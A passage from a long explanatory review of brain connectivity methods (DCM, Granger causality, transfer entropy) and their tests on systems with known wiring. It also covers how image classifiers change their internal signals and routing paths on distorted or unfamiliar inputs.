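The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidences. A difference of 3 in log evidence in favor of the separate model gives a Bayes factor of e³, or about 20. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the separate model now has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. But if the shared model was ten times as probable beforehand, the separate model's odds are only about 2 to 1, or a probability of about 67%.

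A hypothesis such as "separate routes" usually covers several wiring diagrams, so researchers often group models into families and compare the families. Suppose one separate-routes model has a log evidence of −209 and three shared-route models have −211 each. If all four models have equal prior probabilities, the separate-routes model has a posterior probability of 71%. However, the shared-route hypothesis then has a prior probability of 75% only because it includes more models. If each family instead starts with 50%, divided equally among its models, the separate-routes family has a posterior probability of 88%.

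These percentages assume that one of the models in the set is right. If another model with a log evidence of −189 were added, it would have nearly all the probability, and the earlier winner would fall from 95% to almost nothing. The comparison identifies the best model in the set, which may still be a poor description of the brain.

### Real and invented words in the scanner

In *Dissociating Reading Processes on the Basis of Neuronal Interactions*, Mechelli, Crinion and colleagues (2005) scanned 22 healthy volunteers while they silently read regular words such as "shock", exception words such as "cough" and invented words such as "tholt". The lists matched in number of letters and syllables and in frequency of letter pairs. As a baseline, the volunteers also looked at strings of meaningless letter-like symbols.

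Invented words produced more activity than exception words in the dorsal premotor cortex, a frontal area that earlier research had linked to the sounds of words. Exception words produced more activity than invented words in the pars triangularis, a frontal area linked to meaning. Both produced more activity than regular words in a third frontal area, the pars opercularis.

Mechelli and colleagues then fitted a dynamic causal model with seven regions in the left hemisphere. Printed words entered the model as input to three parts of the fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain. Connections ran in both directions between these parts and the three frontal areas, and between all six of these regions and one in the temporal lobe. Each word type could alter any of the 30 connections.

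Three connections from the fusiform gyrus to the frontal lobe changed significantly with word type. Adding the average effect of each word type to the average baseline gives the following strengths:

| Connection | Baseline | Regular words | Exception words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior fusiform to dorsal premotor | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Anterior fusiform to pars triangularis | 0.092 | 0.095 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
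| Middle fusiform to pars opercularis | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.050 |

Mechelli and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence that sound and meaning contribute to reading through distinct neuronal mechanisms, but the estimates look more like changes in the strength of connections. Invented words strengthened the connection to the premotor cortex by about 15% of its baseline, and exception words strengthened the connection to the pars triangularis by about 22%. Neither connection was close to zero for the other kinds of word. If the model is right, the brain reads "tholt" by relying more heavily on a connection it also uses for "shock", rather than by opening a new one.

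The statistical support is reasonably good for the first two connections, whose effects would remain significant after correction for all 120 tests in the published tables. However, the tests compared each word type's effect with zero, not with another word type's effect, which would have been the natural way to show that a change was specific to invented words. The volunteers also read silently, so nobody knows how accurately they would have pronounced the words.

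A bigger limitation for this question is that Mechelli and colleagues fitted only one wiring diagram. They did not compare it with one in which real and invented words used separate connections, so the study provides no Bayes factor for or against a separate route. They also stressed that the experiment could not distinguish between the connectionist and dual-route theories.

*Testing for the Dual-Route Cascade Reading Model in the Brain* used a different connectivity method and compared two models of each path between brain areas. In the "free" model, the path's strength could differ between two conditions, while in the "restricted" model it had to be equal. This comparison can show whether a path's strength changes, but a change from one non-zero strength to another would not amount to a new route. For word reading, the analysis found no significant difference in strength between the paths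 from a visual area to the occipitotemporal cortex and to the parietal cortex (p = 0.92). This result fits poorly with the idea that people read familiar words mainly by one path.

*Disrupted network interactions serve as a neural marker of dyslexia*, a later study that used DCM with three regions, found a sharper contrast. In adults without dyslexia, invented words strengthened the connection from a visual word area to a temporoparietal area. Real words changed the temporoparietal area's influence on the other two regions from excitation to inhibition. A change of sign is more than a change in strength, and it may indicate a change of role. But a connection can also change sign by moving only slightly across zero, so the size of the change matters too.

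Differences in brain activity between real and invented words may partly reflect effort, because invented words take longer to read. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* analysed brain activity with and without response times as a factor. Invented words activated several areas on the left side of the brain more than response times could explain. Longer processing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the difference, although extra activity in an area that is also active for real words is still compatible with a change in strength.

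The best evidence for separate routes in a healthy reading system would come from interfering with one brain area at a time. *Segregation of Lexical and Sub-Lexical Reading Processes in the Left Perisylvian Cortex* reports sites where interference affected the reading of only real words or only invented words. The sites specific to invented words were concentrated in a small part of the left supramarginal gyrus, in the parietal lobe, and those specific to real words lay almost entirely along the superior temporal gyrus. The separation was incomplete and varied between individuals, but it suggests that some tissue is necessary for reading one kind of word and not the other, which average connection strengths cannot establish.

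### The dispute over reliability

In 2012, Lohmann and colleagues questioned whether DCM's procedure for selecting models is valid and argued that researchers do too little to validate the winning model. They also objected that the number of possible models grows explosively with the number of regions. In the reading model, including or excluding each of the 30 connections would produce more than a billion wiring diagrams, even before anyone decided which connections word type could alter.

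Friston and colleagues, who introduced DCM in 2003, defended it in a 2013 reply. They argued that model comparison tests specific hypotheses, so researchers need not search every possible diagram, and that the evidence for a model is always relative to the alternatives. This is a fair answer to the objection about the number of possible models if theory narrows the choice to a few. It is less reassuring about validation, since the comparison will still favour one model even if all of them are bad. Bielczyk and colleagues likewise describe DCM as a method for comparing predefined structures in networks of only a few regions, which requires a specific hypothesis and prior knowledge.

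A later attempt to replicate a well-known result shows how much the conclusions depend on the analysis. In 2007, Fairhall and Ishai used DCM to study three areas that respond to faces. In their winning model, the occipital face area sent signals forward to the fusiform face area and the superior temporal sulcus, with no connections back and none between the two receiving areas. *Revisiting the effective connectivity within the distributed cortical network for face perception* (Kessler, Rusch and colleagues, 2021) tested 24 wiring diagrams on four other data sets, with 83 people in the final analyses.

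The forward connections appeared again, and viewing faces strengthened both, but the rest of the model changed. The most densely connected model, with signals running in both directions between all three areas, ranked first in every group comparison. Emotional faces strengthened the connection to the superior temporal sulcus, whereas in 2007 they had strengthened the one to the fusiform face area. The effect of famous faces did not reappear, though only one of the four data sets could test it.

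Kessler and colleagues reported two kinds of probability for the winning model. Its exceedance probability, the probability that it was more common among people than any other model in the set, ranged from 0.915 to more than 0.999. Its posterior probability, which estimates how often it would be the right model for a randomly chosen person, was only 0.248 to 0.417. The winner was therefore very probably the most common of the 24 models, but it may not have been the right one for most people.

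Which model won also depended on the formula for complexity. The 2007 study used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), older approximations that subtract a fixed penalty from the accuracy for every parameter. The penalty is 1 in AIC and half the logarithm of the number of data points in BIC. Suppose that four extra connections raise the accuracy by 6 in a data set with 300 points. The larger model then scores 2 higher under AIC, which subtracts 4 for the connections, but 5.4 lower under BIC, which subtracts about 11.4.

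The free energy accounts for how parameters vary together, which makes it more sensitive to densely connected models. Kessler and colleagues cite evidence that it favours such models too much. When they repeated their analysis with AIC and BIC, different models scored best, but none matched the 2007 model. The older criteria alone therefore cannot explain why the original structure failed to replicate.

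Even the sign of a connection can reflect how the researcher set up the model rather than the brain itself. Faces appeared to make the fusiform face area suppress the occipital face area, with an effect of −1.13. Kessler and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not allowed faces to change how quickly activity dies away within a region, so the model could limit the extra activity that faces caused only through suppression by other regions.

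The setup can similarly affect whether a change appears to be in the route or in its strength. In the revised model, the connection from the occipital to the fusiform face area had a baseline of only 0.08, and faces added 0.92, so the connection seems to open almost only for faces. But the software's priors hold baseline strengths much closer to zero than they hold condition effects, which may explain part of the contrast. Fairhall and Ishai had not given faces a condition effect and had inferred the influence of faces from the baseline. The same forward signal can therefore look like a permanent connection in one analysis and a newly opened one in another. Researchers cannot look up the true strength of a connection in a living brain, as they can in an artificial network.

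## Connectivity methods tested on systems whose wiring is known

Researchers can check a connectivity method against the actual wiring in a simulated brain, a computer chip or an artificial network, where every connection is known. The results bear on the brain studies of faces and reading, and on whether the same methods would work on a trained network under distribution shift. A trained network's weights stay fixed, so if a connection looks weaker on unfamiliar inputs, something other than its weight must have changed.

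### How the methods define a connection

Correlation measures how closely two signals rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Faber, Antoneli and colleagues (2019) explain in *Critical elements for connectivity analysis of brain networks* that correlation is the same in both directions, so a network drawn from correlations has edges without arrows. Correlation also cannot separate direct connections from indirect ones. Partial correlation tries to do so by removing from both signals whatever the other recorded signals can predict, then correlating what is left.

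Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019) argue in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* that neither measure reliably shows causal connections. In an example with three units, X, Y and Z, there is no direct connection between X and Y. A unit without inputs has a variance of 1, and a unit with inputs is the sum of those inputs and noise of variance 1.

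| Wiring | Correlation of X and Y | Partial correlation of X and Y, given Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | 0.58 | 0 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.50 | 0 |
| X → Z ← Y | 0 | −0.50 |

Correlation suggests a false connection between X and Y in the chain and when they share a source. Partial correlation avoids both errors but suggests a false connection when X and Y both feed Z. Among cases with the same value of Z, a high X tends to go with a low Y because the two have to add up to about the same total.

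Granger causality makes use of time. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe it as a comparison of two predictions of Y, one from Y's own past and one from the pasts of both X and Y. If the second is better, X "Granger-causes" Y. Suppose that the true rule is:

y(t) = 0.5 × y(t − 1) + 0.8 × x(t − 1) + noise

Here x is random from step to step, and both x and the noise have a variance of 1. Including x in the prediction reduces the variance of the errors from 1 + 0.8² = 1.64 to 1. A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, ln(1.64) ≈ 0.49. It measures how useful X is for predicting Y, which Jonas and Kording regard as only tentative evidence that X influences Y.

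Transfer entropy makes the same comparison using uncertainty instead of prediction errors:

transfer entropy from X to Y = H(Y now, given Y's past) − H(Y now, given the pasts of Y and X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Unlike the usual form of Granger causality, transfer entropy does not assume a linear relationship. Suppose y switches between 0 and 1 whenever x was 1 a step earlier, and otherwise stays the same. If x is a series of fair coin tosses, linear Granger causality is zero because the previous value of x does not correlate with y. Transfer entropy is 1 bit because y's past leaves its next value as uncertain as a coin toss, and the previous value of x removes that uncertainty. This rule is the odd-or-even task that the thirty networks of He and colleagues learned.

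None of these measures directly compares two conditions. Interaction regression does, by testing whether the slope between two parts differs:

y = a + b × x + c × s + d × (x × s)

The variable s is 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones. The slope is b for familiar inputs and b + d for unfamiliar ones, so d is the change in slope, while c lets the average of y differ for other reasons. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the connection appears to strengthen, but if d is −0.5, the slope falls to zero and the connection appears to disappear. Brain researchers use this idea in psychophysiological interaction analysis, which Bielczyk and colleagues describe as the study of how a region's coupling with the rest of the brain relates to a task.

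### Two false alarms

Suppose that y = x + noise, and that the noise has a variance of 1. The correlation between x and y is then:

correlation = √(variance of x / (variance of x + 1))

If x has a variance of 4 on familiar inputs and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones, its correlation with y falls from 0.89 to 0.45. The edge has not changed, because raising x by 1 still raises y by 1. An analyst who draws an edge wherever the correlation exceeds 0.5 would omit this one on unfamiliar inputs and could report a route change. Blurred photographs might well cause this error, since blur reduces contrast and could make the signals of units that detect image edges vary less.

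Interaction regression avoids the mistake because the slope is 1 in both conditions. But it can give misleading results when units respond nonlinearly. Many recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another over time, use the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If y = tanh(x), the slope is 1 at x = 0 but only 0.07 at x = 2. If x stays close to 0 on familiar inputs and close to 2 on unfamiliar ones, the regression gives a d of about −0.93, as if the connection had almost disappeared, although its weight is the same.

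Ablation gives the opposite impression. Setting x to zero lowers y from 0.96 to 0 when x was 2, but only from 0.10 to 0 when x was 0.1, where the slope is 0.99. The slope measures how y responds to a small change in x, while ablation measures how much the whole signal contributes, so a unit near its maximum can contribute a lot and still hardly respond to small changes.

In the toy network with two ReLU units, the slope between x2 and the output rises from 0 to 3 when the second gate opens, and the route has changed in this case. A change in slope alone therefore cannot distinguish an opening gate from a tanh unit moving along its curve. An analyst could instead regress a unit's incoming sum, before the nonlinear function, on all its inputs. The slopes would then equal the weights and d would always be zero, which is correct but does not show the effect of the shift.

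Attention is an exception to the rule that connections stay fixed, because the strength of the connection from one token position to another varies with the input. But researchers can read the attention weights directly from the model instead of inferring them from correlations.

### Simulated brain scans

Smith and colleagues published the best-known comparison of connectivity methods in *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (2011). They simulated fMRI recordings from networks they had designed and then tried to recover the connections with a wide range of methods. The data, available on the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page, cover 28 simulations, each with 50 simulated people. The first four simulations use networks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions, according to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*.

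Sanchez-Romero and colleagues later reused the simulator and reported its standard settings. Connection strengths ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and one region influenced another after about 50 milliseconds. Random inputs switched each region on for 2.5 seconds and off for 10 seconds on average. A second model turned the neural activity into a blood-oxygen signal, whose delay varied between regions with a standard deviation of half a second. A ten-minute session gave 200 measurements, one every 3 seconds.

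Partial correlation and several other methods detected connections with high sensitivity when the data were good. Methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. The direction of a connection was much harder to recover than its existence. Smith and colleagues considered one method, Patel's tau, reasonably successful at recovering direction, but Sanchez-Romero and colleagues read the results as showing that no method was useful for this. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports that Patel's tau had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.55 on the 50-region simulation, while the paper's new method had an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a real connection above an absent one, so guessing would give 0.5.

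Lag-based methods fail because the blood response is slower in some regions than in others, which can reverse the apparent order of activity. If region A influences region B after 50 milliseconds, but A's blood response is half a second slower than B's, B appears to lead A by 450 milliseconds in the blood signal. If the blood-response delays are independent and normally distributed, the blood signals keep the true order in only about 53% of connected pairs, and sampling every 3 seconds makes the order even harder to detect.

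This problem comes from the scanner, so it is weak evidence of how Granger causality would perform on an artificial network. *A systematic framework for functional connectivity measures* tested 42 methods on 154 known structures, using simulated signals from populations of neurons. Most methods had a perfect AUC when connections were stronger than 0.9. Granger causality and transfer entropy were the least affected as connections weakened, and could still recover the structures at a strength of 0.6.

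Better methods and more data also made it easier to identify the direction of connections in simulated scans. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues simulated networks with feedback loops, which only 2 of the original 28 simulations had included, and combined ten sessions to give 5,000 measurements per analysis. On average across the simulations, more than 80% of the directed connections identified by each of several methods were real. Two new methods, which use the uneven shape of the signals' distribution, also recovered more than 80% of the real directed connections.

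Another result of the 2011 test applies more readily to artificial networks. Smith and colleagues found that drawing the regions wrongly, so that each signal mixed activity with different functions, severely impaired every attempt to recover the wiring. Averaging all the units in a layer carries the same risk, since a layer may contain parts of several circuits.

These tests mostly measure how well a method detects whether a connection exists, but studying distribution shift requires detecting whether a connection's contribution has changed. One of the 28 simulations comes closer, as *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* describes its connection strengths as varying over time. Dynamic causal modelling selected the correct wiring in all 200 simulations in *Network discovery with DCM*, but it had an advantage because the data were generated by the kind of model it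 fits.

### A microprocessor running three games

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor used in early home computers. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, reconstructed from microscope images, and treated starting up each of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a separate behaviour.

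For the connectivity test, they averaged transistor activity within five regions, much as some brain recordings average the activity of nearby neurons. Two regions were in the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three were the status bits, which record facts about recent results; the registers, which store numbers; and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic.

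Granger causality correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits and the registers influencing the accumulator. In Donkey Kong, it also wrongly indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording did not calculate an accuracy score, but they concluded that the analysis gave little insight into how the processor works.

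The differences between games are a reason for caution in research on distribution shift. The chip's wiring stayed the same, yet a comparison of the inferred diagrams would have suggested that connections appeared and disappeared. Some of the differences could reflect real changes in use, because a game can leave an existing connection idle, but the Granger analysis alone cannot show which ones do.

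Weak correlations between pairs of components are poor evidence that the components belong to separate routes. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent was very inaccurate at predicting how often many of them were active together.

Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so even those that mattered only for Donkey Kong are not specific to that game.

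This objection applies to claims about what a component is for. Ablation is more useful for the narrower question of whether processing depends on different components in different cases. If the chip needs a transistor to start one game but not another, that transistor's contribution differs between the games, whatever operation it performs. Ablation could still miss such a difference if redundant parts compensate for the removed transistor.

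### Simulated neurons and a monkey's cursor

The third test was meant to compare connectivity between tasks, which is closer to the problem of distribution shift. In *Reconfiguring motor circuits for a joint manual and BCI task*, Lansdell, Milovanovic and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons in a monkey's motor cortex while the monkey moved a cursor with its wrist, with the activity of two chosen neurons through a brain-computer interface (BCI), or with both at once.

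Before analysing the recordings, they tested four measures on a simulated network of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. The neurons formed three densely connected groups, with some connections between groups. All 30 neurons received the same input, which rose and fell twice a second and could create correlations between unconnected neurons. The simulation lasted three minutes, and each neuron fired about 17 times a second on average.

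Lansdell and colleagues compared covariance (correlation before adjusting for the size of the signals), transfer entropy and two forms of Granger causality, one that assumed a linear relationship and one that used a model designed for counts of pulses. Transfer entropy identified the true connections most reliably. The result is useful for recordings of pulses, but it comes from one small network, and they did not test whether the measures could detect a change in a connection between two conditions.

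In the monkey, transfer entropy between a chosen neuron and neurons with similar wrist-movement preferences fell when the monkey used its wrist and the chosen neurons together. Transfer entropy between other pairs with similar preferences did not change significantly. Lansdell and colleagues caution that transfer entropy does not by itself represent a causal or anatomical connection, but they say a difference between tasks does show that the neurons' joint pattern of activity has changed. The electrodes were 400 micrometres apart, so direct connections between the recorded neurons were unlikely, and unrecorded neurons may have carried all the influence.

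Lansdell and colleagues also tested a Granger-type score on artificial cursor paths, each built by adding two neurons' signals with known weights. The score rose steadily with a neuron's weight, so it worked well when its assumptions held. In the real task, however, the neuron with more variable activity tended to contribute more to the cursor's movement. They did not find this surprising, since the cursor control gave more influence to neurons that varied more. As with the first false alarm, a higher score may come from a larger weight or from a more variable signal.

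### Which assumptions artificial networks meet

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that a method made for brains can be valid for an artificial network even if the two work differently, as long as the data meet the method's assumptions. Neuroscientists already apply the same analysis to different species. Most artificial networks have no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same activity. Feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, also have no dynamics of their own.

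| Method | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Possible across many inputs | Possible across inputs or time steps |
| Partial correlation | Needs adapting, because units determine one another exactly | Needs adapting for the same reason |
| Granger causality and transfer entropy | Fail in their usual form, because units have no past | Possible if the activity is not too predictable |
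| Interaction regression | Possible, but confuses curvature with a change in connection | Possible, with the same weakness |

Granger causality fails on feedforward networks because they keep no information from one image to the next. If the images come in random order, a unit's past activity does not help predict another unit's present activity, and every connection scores zero. If the images are frames of a video, consecutive images are similar, so a unit's past activity may help predict the activity of units it does not influence. The analysis could even show a later layer influencing an earlier one, which is impossible in such a network.

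Treating successive layers as successive moments does not give an ordinary unit a history, because the unit exists in only one layer. A transformer's residual stream comes closer to having one, because each layer updates the same running total. But the layers have different weights, and the Granger method that Lansdell and colleagues used assumes that the signals' statistical properties stay the same over time. Dynamic causal modelling also suits feedforward networks poorly, because its equation describes activity that changes continuously.

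Recurrent networks do have past states, and they apply the same weights at every step. Researchers can record every unit at every step, which removes the delays and gaps that made lag-based methods fail in simulated scans. The lack of noise remains a problem. Suppose x alternates between 0 and 1, and y copies x one step later. Transfer entropy from x to y is zero even though x is the only cause of y, because y's past predicts y perfectly. If x is instead a series of fair coin tosses, the same connection has a transfer entropy of 1 bit. A shift from irregular to regular inputs would therefore make an unchanged connection seem to disappear.

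*Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* reports a similar result in models of the pyloric network, a real circuit that controls stomach movements in crustaceans. The usefulness of Granger causality depended on whether the neurons fired rhythmically. When they fired irregularly, the method correctly identified a known connection between two types of neuron.

Adding noise to a network would make the lag-based measures easier to calculate but would create other difficulties, which Lindsay discusses for noise correlations (how neurons vary together when the stimulus stays the same). The researcher would have to decide how much noise to add and where, and these decisions could largely determine the result. The noise would also play no part in how the network normally works.

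The absence of noise causes a different problem for partial correlation. In the earlier example where X and Y both feed Z, removing the noise from Z changes the false partial correlation between X and Y from −0.5 to −1, a perfect relationship between two unconnected units. If some units' signals are exact sums of others, the calculation may fail because the matrix it needs to invert has no inverse. Regularised methods can avoid this by adding a penalty that stabilises the calculation, but the penalty affects which connections remain.

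Full access to the network helps more than any of these adaptations. Researchers can measure every unit, which removes the problem of unrecorded neurons, and can change any signal to test its effect. Lindsay cites cases where this access has undermined familiar assumptions. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity matters far less for performance than the neuroscience literature suggests. In recurrent networks, the similarity between activity patterns depends partly on features unrelated to what the networks do. Both findings add to the doubts about inverted-face studies that rely on face-selective channels or correlated activity patterns.

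### Testing an analysis by acting on its result

Lindsay proposes a procedure for finding out which tools of neuroscience work. Researchers first check that a network meets a tool's assumptions, then apply the tool, and finally use the result to predict what an intervention will do. The outcome falls into one of four grades:

- The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
- The result offers some intuition but is too vague to guide an experiment.
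- The result leads to a specific experiment, which has not confirmed it.
- The experiment confirms the result.

Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. An analysis might separate one layer's activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If that separation is right, removing the noise patterns should improve classification. Lindsay recommends choosing the tools and networks in advance and publishing every outcome, so that researchers don't report only successes.

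Both false alarms would fail this test. Adding 1 to x still adds 1 to y, but an analyst who saw the correlation fall from 0.89 to 0.45 might predict that changing x would now have less effect on y. For the tanh unit, removing x matters far more on unfamiliar inputs, but an analyst might infer the opposite from the lower slope. Both analyses reach the third grade because they yield clear predictions that turn out to be wrong.

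As with the proposed ablations of a network's face and object parts, a claim about distribution shift needs predictions for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Ablating a newly opened edge should barely affect familiar inputs. Ablating a strengthened edge should affect both, but unfamiliar inputs more. A change in a component's role is harder to test this way, because ablation only shows how much the component contributes. Patching in the component's signal from another input would be more informative.

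Jonas and Kording prefer to test methods on systems whose workings are already known, such as the microprocessor, where they can compare a method's results with an engineer's explanation. Lindsay disagrees and considers it an advantage that nobody fully understands how a trained network works. Analysts who already know the answer may guide a method towards it, and tests on systems simple enough to explain may favour methods that find only simple explanations.

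Known answers are still useful for measuring errors, especially missed connections, which an analyst might never think to test by intervention. A confirmed prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one, since different circuits can pass the same test. Using both approaches therefore seems sensible, starting with small networks in which the researcher understands every connection and then moving on to trained ones.

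Connectivity measures may remain useful for deciding where to intervene. A recurrent network of 1,000 units has 999,000 possible directed connections between different units, and ablating each one would be slow. A single set of recordings is enough to calculate all the correlations and produce a shortlist. But the shortlist would omit connections like the one in the odd-or-even example, where x controls every change in y but is uncorrelated with it.

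## Distorted and unfamiliar images in image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for distinguishing changes in the strength of signals from changes in the path they take, because researchers can distort an image by any amount and trace the effect through the network. Some studies measure the strength of the signals and mostly find that they weaken. Others extract the path each image takes through the network and find that some altered images take a different path.

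### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Many researchers expected unfamiliar inputs to make networks erratic, giving answers that were both wrong and confident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs moved further from the training data, predictions often drifted towards one constant value, whatever the input showed. That value was usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS), the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all:

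OCS = the constant c that minimises the average of loss(c, correct answer) over the training data

The loss is the score for errors that training tries to reduce, and the OCS depends on which loss the network uses:

- For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the OCS is the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each.
- For a network that predicts a number together with its own uncertainty, the OCS is the average training answer, with an uncertainty as wide as the spread of those answers.
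- For a network that predicts the reward for each possible action, the OCS is each action's average reward.

The third case has a practical use. In one task, a network scored 1 point for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, always naming the same one earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so a network that drifts towards the OCS will come to abstain. The reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training.

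Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, seven of them image datasets. The shifts included artificial corruptions of small photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects, skin lesions from patients in other countries, and blurred faces. They measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Its score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if it separated them perfectly. The networks' predictions came closer to the OCS as this score rose, across three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

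The eighth dataset, Amazon reviews, is weaker evidence. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model's predictions are often less confident on misclassified inputs even without a shift.

The networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger values for it on unfamiliar images, so at least one output grew. This counts against the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs shrink all of a network's outputs, which would also push a classifier's probabilities towards equality and look like drift towards the OCS.

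### Why the signal fades

Kang and colleagues propose an explanation that begins with a single layer, which multiplies its incoming signals by weights and then adds biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few patterns of activity. The incoming activity fits those patterns well for familiar images but badly for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose a unit has weights (2, 0) and a bias of 1. It receives the signals (3, 1) from a familiar image and (1, 3) from an unfamiliar one. The two sets of signals are equally large overall, but their weighted sums are 6 and 2. The unit's output therefore falls from 7 to 3, and the bias's share of that output rises from a seventh to a third. If something similar happens in layer after layer, the biases eventually determine most of the output.

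Kang and colleagues checked each part of this explanation in a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits and in a 20-layer network that classified photographs. They rotated the digits and added noise to the photographs. In the later layers, the weighted signals shrank as the distortion increased, and a smaller share of the activity fitted the weights' main patterns.

They also calculated what the network would output if the signal entering a late layer were zero, which removes everything the image contributes from that point on. The result closely matched the OCS, which explains why fading signals lead to a sensible guess rather than an arbitrary one. The same trends appeared in a 50-layer network tested on sketches and artistic renditions.

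The mathematical argument covers the simpler case of ReLU networks with two classes, no biases in the hidden layers, and training by infinitely small steps. Earlier results show that such training tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training examples by a sufficient margin. In deep and wide networks, this pushes each layer towards responding to a single pattern. If the activity an input produces fails to match that pattern in even one layer, the signal collapses and the output is close to zero.

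A bias in the last layer then determines the answer. Kang and colleagues proved that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, each +1 or −1, of the training examples with the smallest margin. Six positive and four negative examples would give a positive bias. If these examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the OCS.

However, the theorem limits the output only when activity misses the pattern. It does not prove that unfamiliar inputs produce such activity, although the measurements support that hypothesis.

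The evidence favours a change in strength, but not in strength alone. The overall size of a layer's activity doesn't show which units produced it. If three units respond with (6, 0, 0) to a familiar image and (0, 2, 0) to an unfamiliar one, the layer's activity shrinks by two-thirds, and all of it comes from a different unit. The poorer fit with the weights means that the pattern of activity changed as well as its size.

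Two exceptions show that whether signals fade does not depend only on the amount of distortion. The first is adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a mistake. In a digit classifier, they produced larger signals than ordinary images throughout the network, and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution (OCS). Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the network's activity more closely with its weights.

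The second exception is a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the OCS when the faces were blurred, but away from it when the pictures contained impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels). The network estimated higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise would strengthen a signal the network already used, without requiring a new kind of processing.

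### Extracting the path that an image takes

The path formula for ReLU networks defines a route exactly but includes too many paths to list. To compare routes in large classifiers, researchers therefore looked for a small part of the network that could represent the whole network on one image.

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), did this by learning which channels an image needs. Their method leaves the network's weights alone and works on one image at a time:

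- Attach a control gate to every channel. The gate is a number that multiplies the channel's output, and it starts at 1.
- Adjust the gates over 30 steps to minimise the mismatch between the gated network's class probabilities and the original ones, plus a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the gates. The penalty pushes gates towards zero, and no gate may become negative.
- Among the versions that still give the original top answer, keep the one with the lowest total. The channels whose gates remain above zero form the critical data routing path.

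Unlike ReLU gates, these control gates can take any value from 0 to 10, so they can amplify a channel as well as remove it.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, using 50,000 photographs. On average, a path contained 13.5% of the channels. Two simpler methods, which removed channels with the smallest weights or the weakest activity, had to keep about 89% of the channels to preserve the top answer. Switching off the most critical 1% of the channels on each path, about 0.13% of the whole network, reduced accuracy by 33.84%, and switching off the complete path reduced it almost to zero.

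The paths of adversarial images diverged from those of the original photographs in the intermediate layers. In the later layers, they resembled the typical paths for the attacker's target class. Wang and colleagues concluded that this divergence was the main cause of the errors, and trained a classifier to detect adversarial images from their paths.

The divergence in the later layers is less informative than it looks, because the method searches for channels that preserve the network's answer, and the attack has changed that answer. If the network now classifies a deer as an aeroplane, the extracted path has to preserve "aeroplane", so it will probably include channels that favour that label. A shift that leaves the answer unchanged would better test whether the path depends on the kind of image.

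A 2019 method extracts "effective paths" through a network by working backwards from the output unit for the predicted class. It ranks the unit's incoming connections by contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the incoming signal, and keeps the fewest that together supply a chosen share of the unit's total, such as half. It then does the same for the units at the other end of those connections, and continues back to the image. Merging the paths of many training images from one class gives a typical path for that class, which can be compared with a new image's path. A simple linear classifier based on these comparisons detected adversarial images, including those from types of attack missing from its training data.

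Effective paths have the advantage of using the signals that the full network produced. But because they depend on each connection's share of a unit's total input, a change in strength can look like a change in route. Suppose that three connections contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a unit on a familiar image. The first supplies more than half of the total of 10, so it forms the path alone. If an unfamiliar image reduces the first contribution to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the total falls to 7 and no single connection supplies more than half. The second connection therefore joins the path, although its signal has not changed.

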